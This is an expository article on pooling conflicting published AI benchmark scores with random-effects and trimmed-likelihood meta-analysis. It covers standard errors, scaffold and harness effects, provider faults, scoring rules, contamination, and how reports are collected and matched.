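# Trimmed-likelihood meta-analysis of published AI benchmark scores: pooling reports that disagree

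## What it means to pool published benchmark scores

Trimmed-likelihood meta-analysis is a statistical method for combining several published measurements of one quantity when some of them may be wrong. The analyst sets the share of measurements to discard, and the fitting procedure finds the ones that agree least with the rest. Zheng, Barber and colleagues developed the method at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a global health centre at the University of Washington, in *Trimmed Constrained Mixed Effects Models* (2020). Benchmark scores for AI models pose a similar problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Several parties often publish a score for the same model on the same benchmark, including the model's developer, rival companies, academic groups and leaderboard operators, and these scores frequently disagree.

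One disagreement concerns the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on MultiChallenge, a benchmark from Scale AI. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues assembled the benchmark's 273 conversations in *MultiChallenge* (2025) to test whether a model's last reply respects what came earlier, for instance by leaving nuts out of a dessert recipe after the user has mentioned an allergy. A second language model, the judge, answers one yes-or-no question about each reply, and the score is the percentage of replies that pass. NVIDIA's paper on its own model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reports 58.29 for GPT-OSS-120B. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, which the benchmark's owner runs, lists 45.34. Chang, Cheng and colleagues pointed out the conflict in *Rufus-Air* (2026) while collecting baselines for a model they trained at Amazon.

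Two published scores for GPT-OSS-120B differ by 13 points, enough to reverse its ranking against Nemotron 3 Super. In NVIDIA's table, GPT-OSS-120B leads 58.29 to 55.23. Chang and colleagues ran Nemotron 3 Super themselves, got 50.7, and compared that with the leaderboard's 45.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so Nemotron leads by 5.4 points in their table.

Chang and colleagues chose a single score by a rule of precedence. They preferred the developer's own figure to other sources, let the benchmark owner's leaderboard override everything else, and left out any score whose benchmark version did not match theirs. That rule gives 45.34, while a plain average of 45.34 and NVIDIA's 58.29 gives 51.8. Before averaging, it helps to check the dates. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes how Scale AI switched to a new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and revised 54 tasks, about a fifth of the original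 set. The change is dated 3 February 2026 on the leaderboard, and NVIDIA's score may well come from the older version. If so, the two scores measure different things, and their average is not an estimate of either. Pooling needs a target quantity, which is the exact quantity the analyst wants the pooled figure to estimate. Here that might be the model's pass rate on the revised tasks under the new judge.

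### Reports, harnesses and scaffolds

The unit of such an analysis is the report, which is one published score for one model on one benchmark, together with its source and the known setup details. A report is first-party if it comes from the model's developer and third-party if it comes from anyone else. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records this distinction for each entry in its public database of evaluation results. The leaderboard's 45.34 is a third-party report. The 58.29 is harder to label because NVIDIA did not specify how it obtained that score. For rival models, it used official numbers where they existed and otherwise either took figures from public aggregators or ran the benchmark itself.

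Much of the difference between two reported scores comes from the software used in testing. The harness is the software that prompts the model, extracts its answers and scores them. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work as an agent, and it affects scores on tasks that take many steps. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Super on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and obtained three legitimate scores: 60.47 with the OpenHands scaffold, 59.20 with OpenCode and 53.73 with Codex.

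### How much disagreement chance produces

Some disagreement needs no explanation. A model that answers a finite set of questions, with some randomness in its answers, will score a little above or below its long-run rate. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a score that is a simple proportion of right answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

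standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the proportion right and n the number of questions. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. A model that scores 78% on it has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 198) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) that runs from about 72% to 84%. The research organisation Epoch AI saw variation of this size in practice: OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond under various prompts and temperature settings, and the differences were not statistically significant. The interval itself is an approximation that relies on n being large. *Position* (2025) makes the case against such intervals below a few hundred questions, which puts GPQA-Diamond near the edge of where they are safe.

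For the gap between two independent scores, Miller combines the two standard errors as √(s₁² + s₂²). None of the sources applies this formula to MultiChallenge, but the calculation is simple. With 273 conversations, the scores 58.29 and 45.34 each have a standard error of about 3.0 points, so their difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The observed gap of 12.95 points is three times that, so chance is a poor explanation. NVIDIA's 55.23 and Amazon's 50.7 for Nemotron 3 Super are 4.5 points apart, about one standard error of the difference, so chance could reasonably explain that gap.

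Miller's formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population, so it counts two kinds of luck, in which questions were chosen and in how the model answered them. This matters for pooling because two reports on the same benchmark share the first kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar ones. The simple formula suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication. The MultiChallenge leaderboard prints 45.34 ± 2.15, where the formula would give ± 5.9, presumably because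 the narrower figure reflects variation between repeated runs on fixed questions.

Chang and colleagues also list three scores for Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, on AIME 25, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems: 92.92 from Red Hat AI, 90.36 from NVIDIA and 89.48 from Li Auto. None of these scores is a whole number of problems out of thirty, so each must be an average over repeated runs. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, and the choice of problems affects all three scores alike. Whether the 3.4-point range is noise therefore depends on how many runs each score averages. An analyst who instead uses the standard error for a single pass, which is 5.5 points at 90% on thirty problems, will tend to overlook real differences between setups.

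### Averaging reports by their precision

Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from separate studies of one quantity. Its home is medicine, where a dozen trials of a drug may each be too small to settle anything. In the simplest version every study estimates the same true value μ, and study i reports y_i with standard error s_i. The pooled estimate is a weighted mean,

μ̂ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1 / s_i²,

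and its standard error is 1 / √(Σ w_i). Weighting by the inverse of the variance gives the least variable of all unbiased weighted averages, provided the errors are independent. The rule is intuitive for benchmark scores. A run on four times as many questions has half the standard error and so gets four times the weight, much as if the analyst had tipped all the questions into one pile and counted.

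The assumption of one shared true value is the weak point. A score under OpenHands and a score under Codex do not differ by chance alone, and no number of extra questions would bring them together. The random-effects model allows for this:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i.

Here e_i is chance error, with standard deviation s_i, and u_i is how far the true value behind report i is from the common mean μ. The model takes the u_i to be normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ (tau), the between-report spread. If τ is 4 points, even reports based on unlimited questions would scatter by about 4 points around μ. This model is the simplest case of the mixed-effects model that Zheng and colleagues use. They consider meta-analysis distinctive in that the analyst supplies the error variances s_i² as known inputs rather than estimating them from the data. For benchmark reports, the analyst therefore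 has to work out an s_i for every score, including the many published without one.

Each weight becomes 1 / (s_i² + τ²). When τ is zero, the weights are the same as before. When τ is much larger than the s_i, all reports count about the same. This is reasonable if the spread is genuine, because a very precise measurement of one idiosyncratic setup is weak evidence about the average setup, but it is undesirable if the spread comes from one bad report.

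Suppose three reports disagree about one model's benchmark score. A reports 78 with a standard error of 1, B reports 80 with a standard error of 1.5, and C reports 62 with a standard error of 5. C used fewer than a hundred questions, and its harness failed to recognise many correct answers.

| Between-report spread τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Pooled score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
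| 0 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 78.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.8 | 43% | 40% | 17% | 76.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 36% | 35% | 29% | 74.1 | 6.0 |

When τ is zero, the faulty report has little effect on the pooled score because its imprecision gives it little weight. When τ is 3.8, the report has six times as much influence and lowers the pooled score by two points.

The value 3.8 is what the data themselves suggest. A common way to estimate τ, due to the statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, starts from the weighted scatter Q = Σ w_i (y_i − μ̂)², computed with the original weights. If chance were the only source of disagreement among k reports, Q would average k − 1. The estimate turns the excess into a variance:

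τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ w_i − Σ w_i² / Σ w_i),

or zero if that comes out negative. In the example Q is 12.0 where chance would give about 2, and report C alone contributes 10.5 of the 12.0. Without C the estimate of τ falls from 3.8 to 0.6. So the bad report inflates τ, and the inflated τ then raises the weight of the bad report. Random-effects pooling is the cautious choice in many respects, and the wider standard error in the table is an honest signal that something is off, but the method has no defence against this loop.

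For the two MultiChallenge scores, the same formulas give a τ of 8.7 points, a pooled score of 51.8 and a standard error of 6.5. The τ reflects the disagreement between the scores, but nothing in the calculation shows that one of them probably comes from a superseded version of the test.

### Outliers, and the idea of trimming

An outlier is a report that lies much farther from the others than expected from its standard error and the between-report spread. Some outliers are spurious, meaning they are wrong about the target quantity because of a fault in running, scoring or transcribing. Transcription errors are easy to make. In NVIDIA's paper, for example, one table lists SWE-bench scores of 60.47 for OpenHands and 59.20 for OpenCode, while another lists 60.47 for OpenCode. Other outliers are informative, meaning they are right about something the analysis should capture, such as how well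 the same model can score with a better scaffold.

Trimming fits the model to the h of n reports that agree best with it and gives the other n − h no weight. The trimmed-likelihood estimator chooses those h reports and estimates the mean μ and the spread τ jointly, so an outlying report cannot inflate τ and then be kept because the larger τ makes it look plausible.

In the invented example, trimming one report of three removes C and leaves a pooled score of 78.7. Trimming cannot help with the two MultiChallenge scores, because either one fits perfectly on its own. A third report, the model card on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page, breaks the tie. It also gives 45.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so 58.29 becomes the outlier. But 45.3 is the leaderboard's figure to one decimal place, and the Qwen team may have copied it. If three other companies had copied NVIDIA's number instead, trimming would have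 removed the benchmark owner's own measurement. Trimming keeps the scores that cluster together, so the analyst has to know whether they were measured separately.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied trimmed likelihood to AI benchmark reports. Doing so requires combining robust meta-analysis with research on AI benchmarks, two fields that have developed separately. In robust meta-analysis, Zheng and colleagues provide the estimator and an open-source program, LimeTr, and the worked applications come from global health.

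The other is a recent effort to document AI evaluation results and the conflicts among them. By May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had gathered more than 200,000 aggregate results, in 31 reporting formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They keep conflicting scores, including the two for LLaMA 65B, as valid records, with the discrepancy visible in the accompanying data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closest to pooling. Its page for OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the scores that different organisations published on the same benchmark, along with their range, their number, and a mean with a 95% confidence interval. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, also use published scores of this kind, but less directly.

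## Why reports of the same score differ, and which differences are errors

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, under SEAL, a standardized scaffold, and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. If both runs used the benchmark's 731 public tasks, Miller's formula gives the difference a standard error of 2.6 points, so chance does not explain the 9.5-point gap. Both scores could still be correct. Whether the 55.4% score belongs in a pooled estimate depends on the target quantity.

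### Three possible target quantities

Let θ(c) be the score that a model would average over very many runs under setup c, which covers the harness, scaffold, prompt, sampling settings and hosting service. An analyst might want any of three quantities built from θ(c).

The fixed-setup score is θ(c₀) for one chosen setup c₀. It suits comparisons between models because every model is tested under the same conditions. For example, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model in one terminal-only scaffold, Terminus-2, rather than the developers' own scaffolds.

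The typical score is the average of θ(c) over the setups that evaluators use in practice, provided their software works. This is the mean μ of the random-effects model, and each u_i is one setup's deviation from it. It is the natural target when reports give little detail, but it depends on who publishes and on which of their scores developers choose to release. If half the evaluators change scaffold, the typical score changes even though the model has not.

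The best-elicited score is the highest θ(c) that a stated budget can reach, with the questions and the scoring rule held fixed. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, tools and scaffolds. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that early warning of new capabilities requires this upper bound, and that average performance measures something different. They put the cost of one experiment, in which Claude agents built a C compiler, at about $20,000. Nobody could spend that on each of several hundred benchmark tasks, so the definition has to include a budget. Most reports are therefore only lower bounds on the best-elicited score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound because its deliberately simple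 protocol left out more elaborate strategies, such as a search guided by a program that checks candidate answers.

SWE-bench keeps separate leaderboards for these purposes. One accepts arbitrary systems built around a model, and the other, "Bash Only", compares the models themselves.

55.4 is the wrong number for Opus 4.5's fixed-setup score under SEAL, and an analyst who enters it without recording the scaffold creates a spurious report. If the target is the best-elicited score, 55.4 is more valuable than 45.9, which shows only that the score is at least about 46. If nine other evaluators had published SEAL scores near 46, a trimmed fit would discard 55.4 first. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that doesn't state how the capability was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration.

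### Chance, prompts and temperature

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Miller's formula gives 4.7 points for 95 tasks, and reruns on the same tasks should vary less than that, because the formula also includes variation from the choice of tasks. The judge model is a plausible cause of the extra variation, since it writes new marking criteria for each run. The standard deviation from 23 runs is uncertain by about 0.8 points, so this is only modest evidence that the formula can understate s_i when a model does the marking.

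The highest-scoring of those 23 runs beat the mean by 7.4 points with no improvement in elicitation, so an analyst who treats the highest published score as the best-elicited one is partly selecting for luck.

Different evaluators rarely use identical prompts. In its review of why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond. It found three prompt wordings, and default temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers) of 0, 0.5 and 1. The choice mattered little on this benchmark. Scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across settings, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Reports that differ only in this way can be pooled as they are. Epoch AI warns that prompts have larger effects on agentic benchmarks, where the model works through many steps.

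### Scaffolds

According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites larger swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

Comparing published reports can't separate the effect of the scaffold from the effects of everything else that evaluators do differently. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) held those other differences nearly constant. It ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading, with three attempts each, in three scaffolds: a plain loop of reasoning and acting, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater.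 On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst.

That figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software defect. Counting them as wrong answers hides half of a real scaffold effect, reducing the gap to 14 points, because the defect mainly affected the two planning scaffolds, which were Opus's better ones on these questions. On the easier questions, where the plain loop was Opus's best scaffold, counting them widens the gap from 3 points to 13, so the defect accounts for most of the larger gap. Some confounding remains even without the spoiled attempts, because the plain loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds.

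The effect also varied by model. On the harder questions the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the data went against this. An analyst therefore can't correct every report by subtracting one offset per scaffold, because an offset estimated from Opus would be wrong for GPT-5.5. Estimating a separate offset for each pair of model and scaffold takes more reports than most models have, so in practice much of the scaffold effect ends up in the between-report spread τ.

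### Programming interfaces and model providers

Many evaluators test hosted models using OpenAI's Chat Completions format for programming interfaces (APIs) because nearly every provider supports it. The format has no way to pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it on the next turn. MiniMax (2025) measured how much this lowers the scores of its M2 model, which reasons between tool calls. On Tau², M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning kept and 64 with it dropped. (Epoch AI cites this as a result on tau-bench, the predecessor of Tau².) Dropping the reasoning also lowered M2's score by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, 7.8 on GAIA and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified difference is within chance error.

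MiniMax published these numbers to persuade people to run M2 correctly, preferably through its own API, so a third-party check would be useful. The mechanism is still plausible. A score of 64 is poor evidence of what M2 scores with the best elicitation, but it is the correct score for an analyst whose fixed setup runs every model through Chat Completions.

Reported scores for open models can also differ because many companies host the same weights. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs each, and counted any request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. Scores differed by provider for every model. Some providers refused requests over rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. One route to gpt-oss dropped the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed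 the same at all three levels. Epoch AI considers provider faults the largest source of evaluation errors, and finds them worst for newly released models. The faults look larger in this test than they would in a careful report, because Epoch AI normally reruns evaluations until no errors remain before publishing its own scores.

Provider faults nearly always lower scores. Cutting off a response, for example, can turn a right answer into a wrong one but seldom the reverse. These faults therefore bias the pooled score downward instead of averaging out. Evaluators who use the same faulty provider share the fault, so their reports agree with one another. In the first weeks after a release, when few providers run the model properly, the low scores could even be the majority, and a trimmed fit would then keep them.

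### Missing questions and different scoring rules

Some reports leave questions out. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 489 tasks for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 484 for Epoch's own runs. These omissions usually make little difference. When Epoch removed its 16 excluded tasks from a published result for GPT-5 mini, the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. Epoch puts the largest possible effect at 3.2 points.

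An analyst can work out such a bound for any report. If a model passes a share p of 477 tasks, its share of all 500 would be between 0.954p, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 0.954p + 0.046, if it passed them all. For a score of 70%, the range is 66.8% to 71.4%.

A change of version can shift scores far more. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch reports from before and after the upgrade therefore use different setups, even though the publisher and benchmark name are the same.

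Different scoring rules caused the best-known conflict, between the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced it to three programs that marked the same multiple-choice questions differently. The benchmark's original code took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, and gave 63.6. Stanford's HELM harness required the right letter to be the model's most probable next output overall, and gave 63.7. The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together, and gave 48.8.

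No constant correction would have reconciled the scores, because EleutherAI's rule scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower than HELM's did but scored GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, almost 8 points higher. It also reversed a ranking: Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA 65B under the other two programs and led it under EleutherAI's. The harness's maintainers later changed their code to match the original, which is the right standard for anyone who wants to measure MMLU as its creators marked it. Trimming would also have excluded EleutherAI's score here, because the other two programs were in the majority. Yet 48.8 was a coherent measurement of how well the model ranks complete answers.

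*SafetyRepro* (2026) found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, spanned 21.7 points across evaluation packages. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, spanned 22.7 points. The paper does not treat these differences as disagreement about one quantity, because each package measures something different.

### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

The most thorough measurements of such faults are in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a September 2026 audit by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues. They treat a score as the output of a five-stage pipeline: the dataset, the prompt, the model's run, the extraction and scoring of answers, and the aggregation into one number. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, 48,662 questions in all, first through the original pipelines and then through a harness that standardizes nine settings but leaves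 the questions and reference answers unchanged. When a fault was in scoring, they rescored the stored outputs, which isolates the fault's effect exactly. Changes to prompts or run settings required new outputs.

| Model and task | Original score | Standardized score | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3 | 82.0 | The output limit was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed |
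| Gemma-4, CyberMetric | 4.0 | 95.2 | The model copied a placeholder from the answer template |
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench root-cause mapping | 100.0 | 70.9 | The scorer ignored unreadable answers |
| GPT-5.4, CTI-Bench attacker attribution | 86.0 | 70.0 | Naming a related attacker no longer earns credit |
| GPT-5.4, CyberMetric | 96.0 | 96.0 | No fault affected this score |

GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval came from stray letters in error messages that the scorer counted as answers. Gemma-4's perfect score was based on only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. When unreadable answers were ignored, Primus-Nemotron scored 100% on one task of the SECURE benchmark and 0% on another. Its standardized scores on those tasks were 94.1 and 86.9.

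Berriche and colleagues identified 15 kinds of failure. Where strict and lenient answer extraction disagreed, scores differed by as much as 79.7 points, but the median difference over affected models was 1.3. Trimming suits this pattern of many small discrepancies and a few very large ones. But it does not suit AthenaBench's vulnerability-scoring task, where the released scorer dropped unreadable answers for nine of the ten models. Counting those answers lowered the nine scores by a median of 55.9 points. If every evaluator uses the released scorer, all the reports for one of those models will be inflated, and none will look like an outlier.

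Standardization also reordered the models. Nine of the ten moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the computer-security questions from MMLU, the original and standardized rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that originally ranked higher tended to rank lower after standardization. When the questions were resampled, each large move kept its direction at least 97.7% of the time, though the audit did not test how much results would vary across repeated runs.

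Some changes in the table reflect a different choice of scoring rule rather than a corrected error. GPT-5.4 lost 16 points on attacker attribution because CTI-Bench's lenient rule gives credit for a plausible answer related to the correct one, and the standardized rule does not. Berriche and colleagues list four settings on which reasonable evaluators can differ: how to extract answers, what to do with unreadable ones, whether to give partial credit, and whether to score the model's probabilities or the text it writes. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 45.7% by its text and 86.6% by its probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scores 85.9% by its text and 59.2% by its probabilities. An analyst has to define the target quantity, including the scoring rule, before calling either figure wrong.

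All these scores come from the audit's own runs, so they show how large a pipeline fault can be but not how many published reports contain one. Somebody would presumably question a published 0.3% for GPT-5.4, so faults that produce believable scores are more dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored 36% on the MMLU security questions under the original pipeline and 86% under the standardized one, and a reader who saw only the 36% might well accept it.

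### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score even if the evaluator ran the test correctly.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a direct test of what models could recall from the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original human-written fix, or exact wording from the task, for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

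OpenAI considers about 82 tasks (59.4% of the 138) flawed enough to be extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Passing a flawed task requires knowing requirements it doesn't state, either from training on the repositories or by guessing their conventions very well. The score is therefore weak evidence of Opus 5's programming ability, though that ability may be excellent.

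Contamination raises all the reports of a model's score on the public questions, so they still agree and a trimmed fit has no outliers to discard. A report based on newly written questions would give a lower score and look like the outlier. The inflated scores accurately measure performance on these 500 tasks but overstate ability on new ones, so whether they are errors again depends on which of the two the analysis is meant to estimate.

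The amount of inflation probably differs between models. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models answer 100 benchmark questions after other copies of the same model had deleted, reworded and garbled parts of them. Several models sometimes scored higher on the damaged questions than on the intact ones, by varying amounts, although damage should not make questions easier. Song and colleagues attribute the gains to memories of the benchmark that the fragments reactivate. With only 100 questions and several damaged versions per model, some of the gains could be luck. Their conclusion that similar scores can deserve different confidence is easier to accept than any particular estimate of the inflation.

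### How to treat each kind of report

Before any trimming, an analyst can correct, model, keep or discard a deviating report. Correcting it means repairing the number, by rescoring or rerunning, and then including it. Modelling it means including it with an extra term, such as an offset for its scaffold or a larger error variance. Keeping it means including it unchanged, and discarding it means leaving it out for a known reason. The entries below are judgements that follow from the definitions of the three targets, and no published standard prescribes them.

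| Cause of the difference | Fixed-setup score | Typical score | Best-elicited score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, including a variable judge | Keep, with run-to-run variation in s_i | Keep, with run-to-run variation in s_i | Model, because the highest of many noisy scores is too high |
| Prompt or temperature, with an effect no larger than chance | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Different scaffold | Discard, or model if enough reports exist to estimate the offset for this model | Model, as part of τ | Keep the strongest and model the others as lower bounds |
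| Interface that drops earlier reasoning | Discard, unless the chosen setup uses that interface | Model, as part of τ | Discard |
| Provider fault, such as cut-off answers | Correct by rerunning, otherwise discard | Correct by rerunning, otherwise discard | Correct by rerunning, otherwise discard |
| Missing questions | Correct, or model with the bound as extra error | Correct, or model with the bound as extra error | Correct, or model with the bound as extra error |
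| Faulty extraction, or unreadable answers ignored | Correct, otherwise discard | Correct, otherwise discard | Correct, otherwise discard |
| Different but defensible scoring rule | Correct by rescoring, otherwise discard | Model, as part of τ | Correct by rescoring, otherwise discard |
| Superseded benchmark version | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Contamination, if the claim is about these questions | Keep | Keep | Keep |
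| Contamination, if the claim is about ability on new questions | Model with scores on fresh questions, otherwise discard | Model with scores on fresh questions, otherwise discard | Model with scores on fresh questions, otherwise discard |

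## Collecting the reports and preparing them for analysis

Most published scores come without the details an analyst needs to decide whether to correct, model, keep or discard them. Collecting those details is most of the work, and the order matters because an early mistake, such as filing two models under one name, later looks like disagreement between reports. A workable order is to find the reports, match model and benchmark versions, record who ran what, trace copied scores to their origin, put the scores on one scale, and give each a standard error.

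### Finding the reports

The largest ready-made collection is Every Eval Ever. Each record covers one evaluation run and has fields for the publisher, the model, how the evaluator accessed it, settings such as temperature, and each metric with its range and direction. A record can also include the model's answer to every question. Converters translate the log files of three common harnesses (HELM, EleutherAI's harness, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect) into this format, and volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards.

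The format accepts incomplete records. A stricter one would exclude most published results, but analysts have to work with the missing data. Averaged over the 31 reporting formats, 23% of rows give the temperature and 30% give the sample size used to calculate the uncertainty. In 99% of runs, the platform that served the model is missing or marked unknown, so an analyst usually can't tell from the database whether two low scores came through the same faulty provider.

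Many scores appear only in the tables of research papers. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used language models to extract them. Their program scanned the source files of more than 300,000 preprints from 2023 and 2024. One model picked out the tables of benchmark results, and GPT-4o turned each relevant score into a record with the dataset, subset, model, metric, prompting method and number of worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o then searched the rest of the paper for details missing from the table. The resulting database, LLMEvalDB, has 18,127 records from 1,737 papers. The extraction took a day and cost under $500, while experts working by hand would have needed an estimated 350 hours.

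Two PhD students checked 40 of the records against the papers. They judged 98.8% of the scores correct, along with all the model names, 95% of the dataset names and 86.3% of the prompting methods. Such a small sample leaves the error rate for scores uncertain. If one of the 40 scores was wrong, a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 13%. Even a rate of 1.2% would mean about 220 wrong scores in the database. When an extracted score lies far from the others, the first step is to check it against the table in the paper.

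LLMEvalDB covers only GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long superseded, so its method is now more useful than its data. Newer models should be better at extracting data from papers. Chong and Colindres (2026) found in *LitXBench* that frontier models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat purpose-built extraction programs at collecting measurements from papers on metal alloys. But even a better model can't extract details that a paper omits. Half of LLMEvalDB's records lack the number of worked examples and 30% lack the prompting method, and the students' check suggests that the papers left these out.

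### Matching model and benchmark versions

One model can appear in three sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". *Evaluation Cards*, which draws its scores from Every Eval Ever, resolves such names by looking for an exact match in a table of known aliases, then for a match that ignores capitals and punctuation, then for one that also ignores a short list of suffixes. Names that still don't match stay in the data unchanged. In a hand check of 200 names of each type, this procedure was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors are independent, a score has its model, metric and benchmark all matched correctly only about two times in three. The rate across scores may be higher, because the check sampled names rather than scores, and common names may be matched more accurately.

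If two names for the same model aren't matched, a report can be left out of the analysis, while matching the names of different models can create a disagreement that doesn't exist. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *Evaluation Cards* lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the evaluation group Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 models range from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones. The suffix rule also merges compressed copies of a model with the original. This is convenient for browsing, but compression can lower scores, so an analyst should keep the reported name beside the matched one.

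Hosted models also need a date. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that providers silently redirect a model's name to a newer model. The name "gpt-4o" can therefore refer to different systems in two papers written six months apart. They also ask for the benchmark's release, the exact subset of tasks and the version of the grading program.

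One audit began after researchers tried to reconcile two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they could tell that the scaffolds differed, but not which version of the official scaffold one of the reports had used, because the maintainers had since changed its version tag. The audit scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed their evaluations. Eight papers introducing agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four introducing older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. A single auditor scored each paper once, so the exact values deserve little weight.

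Two runs can use the same benchmark release, recipe and random seed and still get different questions. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. On Entity-Matching, which tests whether two product listings describe the same item, the re-run and the official records each had 1,000 questions with identical numbering but no questions in common. An update to pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had changed the order of the rows from which HELM draws its random sample. Where question-level files exist, matching questions by their text is therefore safer than matching them by number.

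### Recording who ran the test, and how

The analyst needs to record who published a score and who ran the test in separate columns. If NVIDIA publishes OpenAI's own figure for an OpenAI model, the publisher is a third party but the measurement is first-party. LLMEvalDB has no field for who ran the test, and doesn't distinguish scores measured for a paper from scores copied into it.

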